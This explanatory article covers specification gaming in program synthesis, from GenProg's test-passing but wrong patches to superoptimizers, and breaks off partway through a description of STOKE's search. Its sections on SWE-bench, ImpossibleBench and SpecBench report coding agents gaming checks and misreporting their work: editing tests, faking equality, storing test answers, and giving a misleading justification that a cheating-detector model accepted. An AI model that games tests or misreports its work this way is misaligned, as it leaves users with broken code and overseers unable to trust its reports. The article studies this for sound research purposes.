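# Specification gaming in program synthesis and what it shows about optimizing against formal objectives

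## How program synthesis works and where a specification can fail

In program synthesis, a person states what a program should do, and a machine automatically searches for code that fits the statement. For example, FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, writes small text-editing programs from one or two examples that the user types into a column. Repair tools such as GenProg edit a faulty program until it passes its tests. A superoptimizer searches for the shortest or fastest code equivalent to existing code. Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and developers often train them using an automatic checker's scores of the results.

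These tools stop searching when they find a program that meets the stated requirement, but that requirement seldom covers everything the person wanted. The intent is what the person wanted the program to do, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is the machine-checkable statement of success, which may be a set of tests, some input-output examples, a reference program or a logical formula. Specification gaming happens when a program satisfies the specification but fails the intent.

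### The loop

A synthesizer has four parts: a specification, a source of candidate programs, a checker that tests whether a candidate satisfies the specification, and a rule for selecting among the candidates that pass. The blogger evanthebouncy builds about the smallest working example in *a typical synthesis problem*. The task is to fence a rectangular turtle enclosure on a 6-by-6 field so that the grass lies inside and the mushrooms outside. Each program consists of four numbers giving the rectangle's top, bottom, left and right edges. The specification lists four squares, each labeled "inside" or "outside". The source of candidates picks four numbers at random, without using the specification. The checker tests each candidate on the four squares, and the synthesizer returns the first one that gets all four right. After 1,000 failures, it returns nothing.

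Three runs produced three different rectangles, after the checker rejected 146, 31 and 56 candidates. All three satisfy the specification, but one has its right edge in column 6, and the field's columns run from 0 to 5. The checker passes it because the specification has no condition about the edge of the field.

Serious synthesizers search far better than this. Many use counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a rejected candidate comes back with an input on which it fails, and the next candidate must handle that input too. They also choose more carefully among the candidates that pass. *Search-based Program Synthesis* (Alur, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a search that lists expressions in order of size and returns the simplest one that passes. Selection matters because so many candidates can pass. The survey *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) notes that a single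 example, "John Smith" turned into "Smith, J.", may fit millions of the programs FlashFill can express. Most of those would do something the user did not intend on the next row of the spreadsheet. Because they all fit the example, the selection rule determines which one the user gets.

### The formal problem and its weaker form

Le Goues (2020), in *Lecture Notes*, for a course on program analysis, writes the synthesis problem as one line of logic:

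∃P ∀x. φ(x, P(x))

A program synthesizer searches for a program P such that, for every input x, a formula φ, called the specification, holds of x and the output P(x). For a program that returns the larger of two integers, φ requires that the result be at least as large as each input and equal to one of them.

*A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) splits φ into two parts, now called the precondition and the postcondition. The precondition describes the permitted inputs, and the postcondition describes what the output must satisfy. For an integer square root, the precondition is that n is a non-negative integer, and the postcondition is that the output z is an integer with z² ≤ n < (z+1)². Manna and Waldinger's method is to prove that a suitable z exists for every permitted n, using a proof that shows how to find z, and then to extract the program from the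 proof. The resulting program is correct on every permitted input, in the sense that it satisfies φ.

The weaker form drops "for every input". The designer lists inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and the checker confirms only that φ(xᵢ, P(xᵢ)) holds for each of them, as an ordinary test suite does. Both forms are in daily use. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for translating informal requirements into formal ones, contrasts ordinary code-generation benchmarks, which score a program on a finite test set, with verified code generation, which asks for a formal specification and a matching program. The standard term for a program that passes the weaker check comes from *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), which calls a patch plausible if it gives correct outputs on all the inputs in the test suite, whether or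 not it is correct on other inputs.

People settle for the weaker form of specification largely because the strong form is hard to write. Early methods assumed a complete formal statement of what the user wanted, and Gulwani and colleagues observe that writing one often proved as complicated as writing the program. They add that users often do not know the full extent of what they want until they start working with a programmer or a tool. Some of their intent therefore does not exist yet when the specification has to be written.

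Even the strong form does not guarantee that the program does what the user intends, because φ is only a stand-in for that intent. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines I as the set of input-output pairs the user intends and S as the set of pairs the specification admits. Software can compare two formulas, but it cannot compare S with I because only the user knows I.

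A specification is complete when S lies inside I, so that it admits only behaviour the designer would accept. If S extends outside I, programs can game the specification. A specification is sound when it rejects no behaviour the user would welcome. Unsoundness excludes good programs but does not itself admit bad ones. These definitions follow Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026), but Dai and colleagues use the two terms the other way round.

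### Gaming, failed search and motive

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their examples come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm collected it by flipping the block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm, which worked as intended.

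Gaming differs from an ordinary search failure, in which the synthesizer finds no program that satisfies the specification. The task of returning the larger of two integers, x and y, can show both. Alur and colleagues first restrict the candidates to linear expressions, meaning sums of multiples of x and y. No such expression always gives the larger number, so the search fails. Once the candidates may include "if … then … else", the search finds the right program: if x ≤ y then y, else x. If the formula instead required only a number greater than both inputs, the synthesizer could return the maximum plus one. The user knows when a search has found nothing, but would get no warning about this wrong program because the checker would approve it.

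In the same example, the search cannot return "maximum plus one" if the candidate language has no addition. The choice of language therefore excludes some programs that the formula allows, and a designer who enlarges the language to make the search more powerful can let those programs in.

Specification gaming does not require a motive. The random writer in the turtle example does not read its specification, so it cannot look for holes in it. Most of the systems in the record contain only candidate programs and a test for accepting them, with no representation of what the user wanted, so they cannot prefer a cheat to an honest solution. Phrases like "exploiting a loophole" describe the result as the user sees it. Language models are a partial exception, because their training text contains a great deal of information about what programmers usually mean. How far that information guides their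 output is a question for experiment. The definition still applies to them, since it depends only on the specification, the intent and the behaviour.

### A sorting specification, repaired and still open

Sorting a list is a good test case because everyone knows what it means. *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, from the programming site F# for Fun and Profit, imagines a colleague called the "Enterprise Developer From Hell", who writes worthless sorting code that passes whatever check is in place.

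A specification for sorting might require only that each element of the output be no larger than the next. A program that returns the empty list for every input satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbouring pairs to be out of order. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a program can repeat the first element, turning [1, 2, 3] into [1, 1, 1]. Requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements each appearing the same number of times, rules out both programs. A list of integers has only one ordered permutation, so the specification now determines the output for every input. Manna and Waldinger specified sorting this way in 1978, as "ordered" together with "permutation".

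Judged by its outputs, then, the specification is complete for integers. It still accepts programs that nobody would want.

The repaired specification doesn't limit running time, so a very slow program can meet it exactly. *Functional Logic Programming* (2026) gives the example of a permutation sort, which searches through the arrangements of a list for one that is in order. A list of 10 elements has 3,628,800 arrangements, and a list of 20 has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A machine that tried a billion arrangements a second could need 77 years for the longer list. Checking the specification can be just as slow. The first version of the permutation check in the F# tutorial listed every arrangement and never finished.

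A specification that requires only an ordered permutation of the input also leaves out stability, which matters once the list holds records instead of bare numbers. If someone sorts a staff list by name and then by department, a stable sort keeps the names in alphabetical order within each department. An unstable sort may scramble them and still meet the specification. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024), which gives machine-checked proofs about a family of sorting programs, proves stability separately from the permutation property. One of its theorems covers the staff-list case. Sorting by one criterion and then by a second gives the same list as sorting once by the second and using the first to break ties.

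The specification also leaves memory use and side effects open. A program that makes a thousand copies of the list before returning the answer still passes. Manna and Waldinger limited their method to programs that yield an output and do nothing else, so their formulas cannot describe a sort that also deletes a file. A specification can even fail to require that the program finish. The usual statement of program correctness, the Hoare triple (a precondition, a program and a postcondition), covers only inputs on which the program terminates, as *VerusEval* (2026) explains, so a program that loops forever satisfies every postcondition.

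A designer could add stability to the formula, because stability concerns the order of records in the output. Running time is harder to add because the formula relates x to P(x), and neither includes how long the program took.

### Five places where specification and intent come apart

A formula that could be stronger and a formal language that lacks the needed term require different remedies, as do other kinds of gap in a specification. The table lists five kinds, each with a bogus or useless "sort" that the specification would accept.

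| Where the gap lies | How it arises | A "sort" that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests | The checker tries only some inputs | Looks up stored answers to the test inputs |
| A formula that is too weak | The formula covers every input but admits wrong outputs | Returns the empty list, where the formula requires only order |
| Properties the formal model omits | Something that matters has no term in the formal language | Tries every arrangement of the list |
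| Assumptions the program can defeat | The check is meaningful only under a condition that the program can make false | Empties the input list and returns an empty list, before the checker compares the two |
| A checker the program can influence | The program's actions reach the procedure that judges it | Shuts down the test run early and reports success |

A specification can have too few tests, in the extreme case only one. F# for Fun and Profit's *The Return of the Enterprise Developer From Hell* discusses an interview question specified by a single example, in which the input "aaaabbbcca" should yield each run of letters with its length. A program that returns that answer for every input satisfies the specification. Adding tests can rule out more programs, but any finite list leaves the program's behavior on all other inputs unspecified. Individual tests can also be too weak. Qi and colleagues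 found tests that checked only whether the program exited with the success code, regardless of what it had printed.

Weak formulas can be hard to spot. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, for finding the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list satisfies it because the formula never requires shared elements to appear in the result. Automated testing of the specification found the flaw, and changing an "if" to an "if and only if" fixed it.

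Dai and colleagues report a similar error. The task was to return the largest position at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 formulas sampled from one language model, 8 shared an error that allows −1 as the answer for every list, and only 5 were correct. A faulty program that stops its scan one step early returns −1 on [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the right answer is 1, and the flawed formula accepts it. A majority vote among the formulas would have chosen the flawed one.

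Preconditions can cause the same problem in a way that is harder to notice. *VerusEval* points out that if no input can satisfy the precondition, every program verifies. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of machine-checked fixes to real software, describes a milder case, in which an overly strict precondition lets a program verify even though the proof covers too few inputs.

If the formal model omits something, such as running time, refining the existing formula won't capture it. *SWE-Proof* found another kind of omission in large codebases, where a fix touches several functions and files. A specification can be correct for the functions it models while the fix is wrong in the functions it leaves out. The language models in that study mostly wrote specifications that were correct but incomplete in this way.

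A specification's assumptions can create a loophole, because a requirement of the form "if A holds, then guarantee G" is true whenever A is false. This is harmless if the program cannot affect whether A holds. If it can, it can satisfy the requirement by making A false. Often nobody has written A down. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. The designer had assumed that the simulator's physics was sound. Krakovna and colleagues remark that such assumptions are mostly details the designer never thought of.

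The last kind of gap, a checker within the program's reach, is listed separately from assumptions because rewriting the formula does not fix it, even though "the checker works as built" is itself an assumption. The remedy is to keep the program away from the checker. Krakovna and colleagues stress that every specification has a physical form. A reward function is stored in a computer's memory, and a test suite is a set of files that a program with the right permissions can edit. In the comments on *Specification gaming*, a reader questioned the distinction, asking why anyone who had faithfully captured the human concept of a task should worry about anything else. Krakovna replied that even a perfect reward function has to be implemented, that the implementation must rest on correct assumptions about the environment, and that the system under training must not be able to tamper with it.

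## Repairs and code that pass the tests but do the wrong thing

GenProg, an early repair tool for C programs, really did produce a sorting program that returned an empty list. It also produced a program that deleted the file its checker needed. Other researchers later checked GenProg's published patches and counted how many fixed the bug, so there are rates for test-based repair as well as anecdotes. Similar counts now exist for coding agents, language models that write, run and revise code. Unlike GenProg, these agents can read a description of what the user wants.

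### How GenProg works

*GenProg*, a 2012 paper by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, explains its method with a bug in a small web server called nullhttpd. Browsers send GET requests to fetch pages and POST requests to submit data. A POST request includes the length of its data, and nullhttpd used that number without checking it. An attacker who gave a negative length could overrun the server's memory and crash the server or take control of it.

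GenProg needs the faulty source code and two sorts of test. A negative test fails because of the bug. Here it sends a malicious POST request and checks whether the server is still running. Positive tests already pass, and they stand for behaviour that the repair must keep, such as fetching the page index.html. The search then goes like this:

1. GenProg records which statements each test executes. A statement that only the negative test reaches gets a weight of 1. If a positive test reaches it too, it gets a small weight, such as 0.01. GenProg never modifies statements that the negative test does not reach. In nullhttpd, the weights direct the search to the POST code.
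2. It creates a population of altered copies of the program. Each mutation deletes a statement, inserts another statement after it, or swaps two statements. Inserted code comes from elsewhere in the same program, because a program that mishandles a case in one place often handles it correctly in another.
3. It compiles each variant and runs the tests. The variant's score, or fitness, is a weighted count of the tests it passes. GenProg discards variants that do not compile or that pass nothing.
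4. High-scoring variants become the parents of the next generation. GenProg cuts two parents at the same point, exchanges everything after the cut, and mutates again.
5. The cycle repeats until a variant passes every test or the time runs out. GenProg then strips out any changes that the tests do not require.

On nullhttpd, GenProg produced a good repair by copying a length check from another function into the POST code. But the tests were its only information about what a web server should do. Le Goues and colleagues point out that only the positive tests rule out a variant whose request-handling function returns nothing. That variant would pass the negative test, because a server that handles no requests cannot crash on a bad one.

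*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk by one of GenProg's creators, describes an early run on nullhttpd with five tests, such as fetching index.html. GenProg's fix removed POST handling. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg found a high-quality repair.

### Empty lists, deleted files and sleeping programs

The best-known GenProg stories appear in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed them with a program that always output an empty list.

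In another, the fitness function compared each variant's output with the ideal output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores but were plainly still broken. One variant had deleted the target files, and with those files missing, every variant in the population got a perfect score. In a third story, processor time was limited to stop runaway programs, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

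The sorting story is second-hand, since Weimer's slides attribute the trial to Lincoln Laboratory and Lehman and colleagues cite Weimer's talk for it. The deleted files and the sleeping programs come from the GenProg team's own work. For the deleted files, Lehman and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, all three of whom also co-wrote the collection.

Weimer also reports that some of the team's variants killed the command shell that had launched them. Others sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose servers the team was renting, warned that it suspected spam. In another of Weimer's examples, GenProg found a patch for the programming language PHP that made it crash every time, and a mismatch between two parts of the test system caused each crash to be recorded as a pass.

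The empty list passed because the tests checked too little. With the deleted files and the PHP crashes, the program disturbed the procedure used to judge it, a problem that more sorting tests would not fix. These examples don't show how often such failures happen. Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions, and they also say that GenProg "is often successful".

### The published patches, re-examined

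In 2015, Qi and colleagues rechecked the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the test inputs and compared its outputs with the correct ones. Most of the patches gave a wrong output on at least one input from the same test suite used to accept them. These included 304 of GenProg's 414 patches, 76 of the 120 RSRepair patches that they examined and 27 of AE's 54.

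The cause was a weak proxy, Qi and colleagues' term for an acceptance test that checks for some sign of success but doesn't check the output. Of the 78 test scripts for the image library libtiff, 73 checked only for exit code 0, the success code. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches on this basis, and 137 of them gave wrong outputs. Qi and colleagues believe libtiff's own developers wrote these scripts.

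The check on PHP patches failed less directly. The script that ran PHP's tests was itself a PHP program, and GenProg's test harness ran it using the newly patched PHP. The harness then looked at only part of the exit code, and that part is zero when a program crashes, so a crash counted as a pass. This is the mismatch in Weimer's story. The published results had listed repairs for 28 of 44 PHP defects, but only 5 of those defects had a patch that gave the right outputs.

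A patch that properly passes the tests is plausible, but it may still be incorrect. Qi and colleagues therefore examined each plausible patch in context and, for each incorrect one, wrote a new test that exposed the fault. Only 5 of GenProg's 414 patches were correct.

| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
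| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new tool) | 27 of 105 | 3 |

The benchmark may partly explain the low total. Qi and colleagues classified 36 of the 105 "defects" as deliberate changes in what the software did rather than bugs.

The last row of the table is Kali, a tool that Qi and colleagues built after noticing that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches did the same thing as a single edit that removes functionality, such as deleting a block of code or making a function return early. Kali can only make edits of this kind, by forcing a condition to be always true or always false, inserting a return statement, or deleting a statement. It matched or beat the other three tools on both counts. In three cases, removing functionality was the correct repair.

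Patches that passed the tests were usually incorrect. Typically, only one test exercised the faulty feature, so a patch could pass by disabling it. One libtiff defect was an incorrect check for integer overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches broke everyday functions such as decompressing files. A human developer with the same weak tests would know that a compression tool has to decompress. Qi and colleagues conclude that such test suites may be adequate for people, who understand the application, but not for an automatic search.

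They also checked whether better tests would lead GenProg to correct patches. They corrected the test scripts, added the tests that had exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the cases where it had failed. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches.

One explanation is that GenProg could not express the right patches. Another tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Another possibility is that the search had poor guidance, because most defects had only one failing test. The unpatched program therefore already scored one point short of perfect, which left almost no room for the score to reward partial progress.

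### Repairs scored on held-out tests

Judging by hand whether a patch is correct takes skill, and people may disagree about the answer. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, used a second test suite instead. It was written by Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Le Goues, who was lead author on the GenProg paper. They collected 998 faulty programs that students had submitted for six assignments in an introductory C course. One assignment was to find the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions to the six were 13 to 24 lines long.

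Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a program called KLEE generated the other to exercise every branch of a reference solution. The tools built patches using the instructor's tests, and Smith and colleagues scored the patches on KLEE's tests. They borrowed the word "overfitting" from machine learning to describe a patch that passes the tests used to build it but fails the others.

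By definition, every patch passed all the tests the tool had used. The median GenProg patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. These scores somewhat overstate the tools' success, because a faulty program may already pass many of the held-out tests before repair. When a program originally passed most tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them.

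Larger samples of the instructor's tests led to better patches. Patches did much worse when KLEE's tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests evaluated the result. KLEE's suite covered every branch of the reference solution, so branch coverage alone is a poor guide to how well a suite specifies what the instructor wanted.

The students overfitted as well. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but not the tests themselves, and their final versions did not generalise significantly better than the tools' patches, which generalised poorly. These were very small programs, but the result is evidence that overfitting is not limited to blind search.

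### What GenProg's creators say about repair quality

In a talk that predates both 2015 studies, Weimer said that the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite. The talk also recommends asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. For example, a program that prints nothing passes any test that only checks that a certain bad string is absent from the output. Qi and colleagues' rerun fits Weimer's formula. The weak tests had let bad patches through, and once the tests were better, the technique limited the quality of the repairs.

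In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on the debate and accept that tests are only partial specifications. Their defence concerns how people use patches and how researchers judge them. They originally imagined that the tool would suggest patches to developers, and that even a wrong patch might save time by showing where the bug is.

They also think that the now-standard comparison with the developer's own fix is probably too strict. In the directory server OpenLDAP, GenProg removed a faulty loop that handled very large request tags. This limited tags to a maximum of 127. The official fix did not impose that limit, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. In another experiment, a patch closed a security hole in a web server's PHP by disabling single-character string replacement. When the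 team replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that losing a little functionality may be acceptable if an attack is under way and nobody is on duty.

The argument holds where someone has measured the downside of the deletion, as the team did here. Human review is a less certain safeguard. Qi and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which developers answered questions about maintaining code that contained GenProg patches. Those patches were at least as easy to maintain as human ones, and nothing in the study indicates that any developer noticed they were wrong. Since the questions were about maintenance, this was not a direct test of review. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study that tested review more directly. Developers who were given a correct patch were much more likely to fix the bug, while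 an overfitted patch lowered their chances by a smaller amount.

### Coding agents and the tests in SWE-bench

GenProg took code and tests as input, while a coding agent also gets a request in ordinary language. When several programs would pass the tests, the agent can use the request to work out which one the user wants. In the benchmark SWE-bench, for example, each task gives the agent a real software project and the text of a reported issue, and the score depends on the project's own tests. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks.

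If the written request helps, a smaller share of the passing patches should be wrong, and the available counts suggest that this is the case. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier studies. One found that 12.75% of 251 patches from an agent built on GPT-4 were incorrect but passed the tests. The other found that, on average, 7.8% of plausible patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong.

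A stricter audit, *SWE-ABS* (2026), found more wrong patches that had passed the tests. Where existing tests never run the code that a patch changed, it traces which code is relevant to the patch and generates tests that reach it. Where they run that code but accept behaviour that only looks right, it creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. The patches came from the 30 top-ranked submissions, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) notes that all 30 changed rank.

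GenProg found plausible patches for 18 defects, but correct ones for only 2 of them. A language model that gets one patch in five wrong is a great improvement, though the comparison is rough because the programs, the tests and the standard of correctness all differ. The language model also has advantages over random edits besides seeing the request.

The 20% may also include some good patches, because tests can be too narrow as well as too weak, particularly when someone derives them from one reference solution. Before reporting results, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. Human-written tests can have the same fault. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 Verified tasks, chosen because models' results on them varied from run to run, and had experienced engineers review each task at least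 six times. The reviewers found tests that required one particular implementation or behaviour that the issue never mentioned. A revised edition of SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, corrects 102 of its 731 tasks, 75 of them because the tests required particular strings, types, orderings or edge-case behaviour that the task had not specified.

An overly narrow test only made GenProg's search harder. An agent given such a test faces a conflict between the user's request and the tests, and it may pass the tests by doing something the user did not ask for.

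### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that no program can satisfy both the tests and the written description. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. For example, if the description implies that an input of 2 should give 4, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input. An agent can pass only by violating the description, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

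For each version, they built 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. A language model altered the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered tests that the original correct patch or an empty patch could pass. The team told agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to modify the tests.

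Leading models of 2025 often passed anyway. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests. In one task where a value had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the value in a new type that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 added a counter to one function so that it returned a different answer the second time a test called it. Like GenProg's programs, these satisfy the check but defeat its purpose. Unlike GenProg, the models were given a statement of that purpose in the prompt and told to put it first.

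The wording of that instruction made a large difference on the smaller problems. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a high rate there may partly reflect contradictory instructions. That explanation is less likely for the 54% on SWE-bench, which came from the strict prompt. Loosening the prompt raised that rate only to 66%.

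A tool such as GenProg can return only a passing program or nothing, but an agent can also report that the task makes no sense. When Zhong and colleagues gave the agents a set phrase for requesting human help, which ended the run at once, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero but also lowered performance on the normal tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the agents from editing them but not from using the other methods.

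An agent's explanation of its work can also make review harder. One task asked for a fix to make Django, a web framework, use two new option names in place of outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match the test and justified it as "backward compatibility". A second model, assigned to detect cheating, accepted the explanation. Models in that role caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

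These rates apply when honest success is impossible, which is unusual, so they do not measure the share of everyday agent-written code that defeats its purpose.

### Long tasks with visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that an agent can complete honestly. Its method resembles that of Smith and colleagues, but the programs are far larger. The 30 tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues say that the held-out tests add no requirement beyond the written specification, and a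 reference program passes both sets.

Their measure is a subtraction:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

The agents, which ran on models including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap grew with the size of the task. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21), since some small tasks have tricky interactions and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

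Most of the gap looks less like trickery than the term "reward hacking" suggests, though Zhao and colleagues use that term for all of it. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. A more common fault was "feature isolation", in which each feature works alone but the parts do not share the information they need to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. A well-meaning programmer who lacked the necessary skill could produce the same result, and stronger models did have smaller gaps. The gap is a sound measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it is little help in identifying the cause.

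In one case, OpenAI's agent Codex plainly exploited the tests when asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs, and built a 2,900-line table that matched each test program to its stored output. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But the run used an outer search procedure that keeps several candidate programs and builds on the one with the best visible score, and this procedure selected the table. Codex could read that the user wanted a compiler, but that didn't help because the selection rule, like GenProg's, used only the number of tests passed.

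Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the held-out tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that could already do the work and lacked only the feedback, but can backfire when the combinations are too hard for it. GenProg's rerun with better tests fits the same pattern, since it produced no patches.

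## Superoptimizers that check equivalence on test inputs

A repair tool such as GenProg depends on whatever tests the developers wrote. A superoptimizer has an advantage because it starts from a working program, which it can run to get the right answer for any input. Its specification also covers every input, since the new code must always give the same output as the old. Checking this is hard because a function of one 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a search may go through millions of candidates. Superoptimizers have therefore relied on tests for some or all of the checking since the first one appeared in 1987.

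### Massalin's superoptimizer

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduces the idea with the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The C compiler on a Sun-3 workstation translated the function into nine machine instructions, and Massalin thought a clever programmer could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction program with no conditional jumps for Motorola's 68020 processor.

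The program uses two registers, d0 and d1, and a carry bit, which records whether an addition carried out of the register's top bit or a subtraction borrowed into it. The input x starts in d0, and the answer ends in d1.

| Instruction | Effect | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | Doubles d0 and moves its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
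| subx.l d1,d1 | Subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| negx.l d0 | Subtracts d0 and the carry from zero; the new carry is 1 unless both were 0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| addx.l d1,d1 | Doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Massalin's tool generates every combination of instructions from a chosen subset, first of length one, then of length two, and so on, until one matches the original program. The earliest version checked for a match exactly, by writing each program's output as a Boolean formula over the input bits and comparing the formulas. For an instruction such as addition, the formula could have around 2³¹ terms. This version tested about 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of three instructions.

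Massalin then ran each candidate on a few inputs and discarded it at the first wrong answer. This let the tool test 50,000 programs a second and find programs of 12 instructions in several hours. The few survivors were supposed to go through the exact check next, but they hardly ever failed it, and the formulas for most interesting programs did not fit in memory. Massalin dropped the exact check, inspected the results by hand, and had "yet to find an incorrect program".

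The choice of inputs helped. For the sign function, the first three were −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate any program that always gives the same answer or returns its input. Every number from −1024 to 1024 followed. These tests cover only about one in two million of the possible 32-bit inputs, so the shortness of the programs must have helped too. A program with only a few arithmetic instructions can't treat many inputs as special cases, and one that looked up stored answers for 2,049 inputs would be far too long for the search to reach. The most negative 32-bit number, −2³¹, was not among the tests, and doubling it leaves 0 in the register. The four-instruction program still handles it correctly because the carry from the second step is 1.

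Massalin's error-free record is based on one person's reading of programs about 4 to 13 instructions long, which mostly used only registers. Results for code with pointers were inconclusive. The GNU superoptimizer, a free tool written between 1991 and 1995, used the same generate-and-test approach. According to its documentation, a sequence "might be incorrect with a very small probability", though its author had never encountered an incorrect one. The longest sequence it had produced was seven instructions.

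### How STOKE scores a candidate

Exhaustive search becomes impractical on a modern processor with hundreds of instructions. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, present STOKE, which makes random changes to a program and keeps a score. For an original program T and a rewrite R, the score is a cost to be made as low as possible:

c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

The performance term, perf, estimates running time by adding up the average delay of each instruction. The correctness term, eq, is zero only if R and T give the same results on every input. Schkufza and colleagues could have computed eq with a prover, but theirs ran fewer than 100 checks a second. A prover's yes-or-no answer also can't guide the search toward candidates that are closer to correct.

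STOKE therefore runs each candidate on test inputs, 32 by default, and counts the bits that differ from the original's output:

eq′ = Σ over tests (wrong register bits + wrong memory bits + penalties for errors such as crashes)

If the right value is 1111 and the candidate leaves 0000 in that register, STOKE counts four wrong bits. If 1111 turns up in a different register, STOKE adds only a small penalty for the misplacement. On one cryptographic routine, a stricter count that gave no credit for values in other registers did little better than a purely random search in the time that the lenient count needed to reach zero.

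The search proceeds in four steps:

1. STOKE starts either from random instructions, to look for a new algorithm, or from the original program, to improve it.
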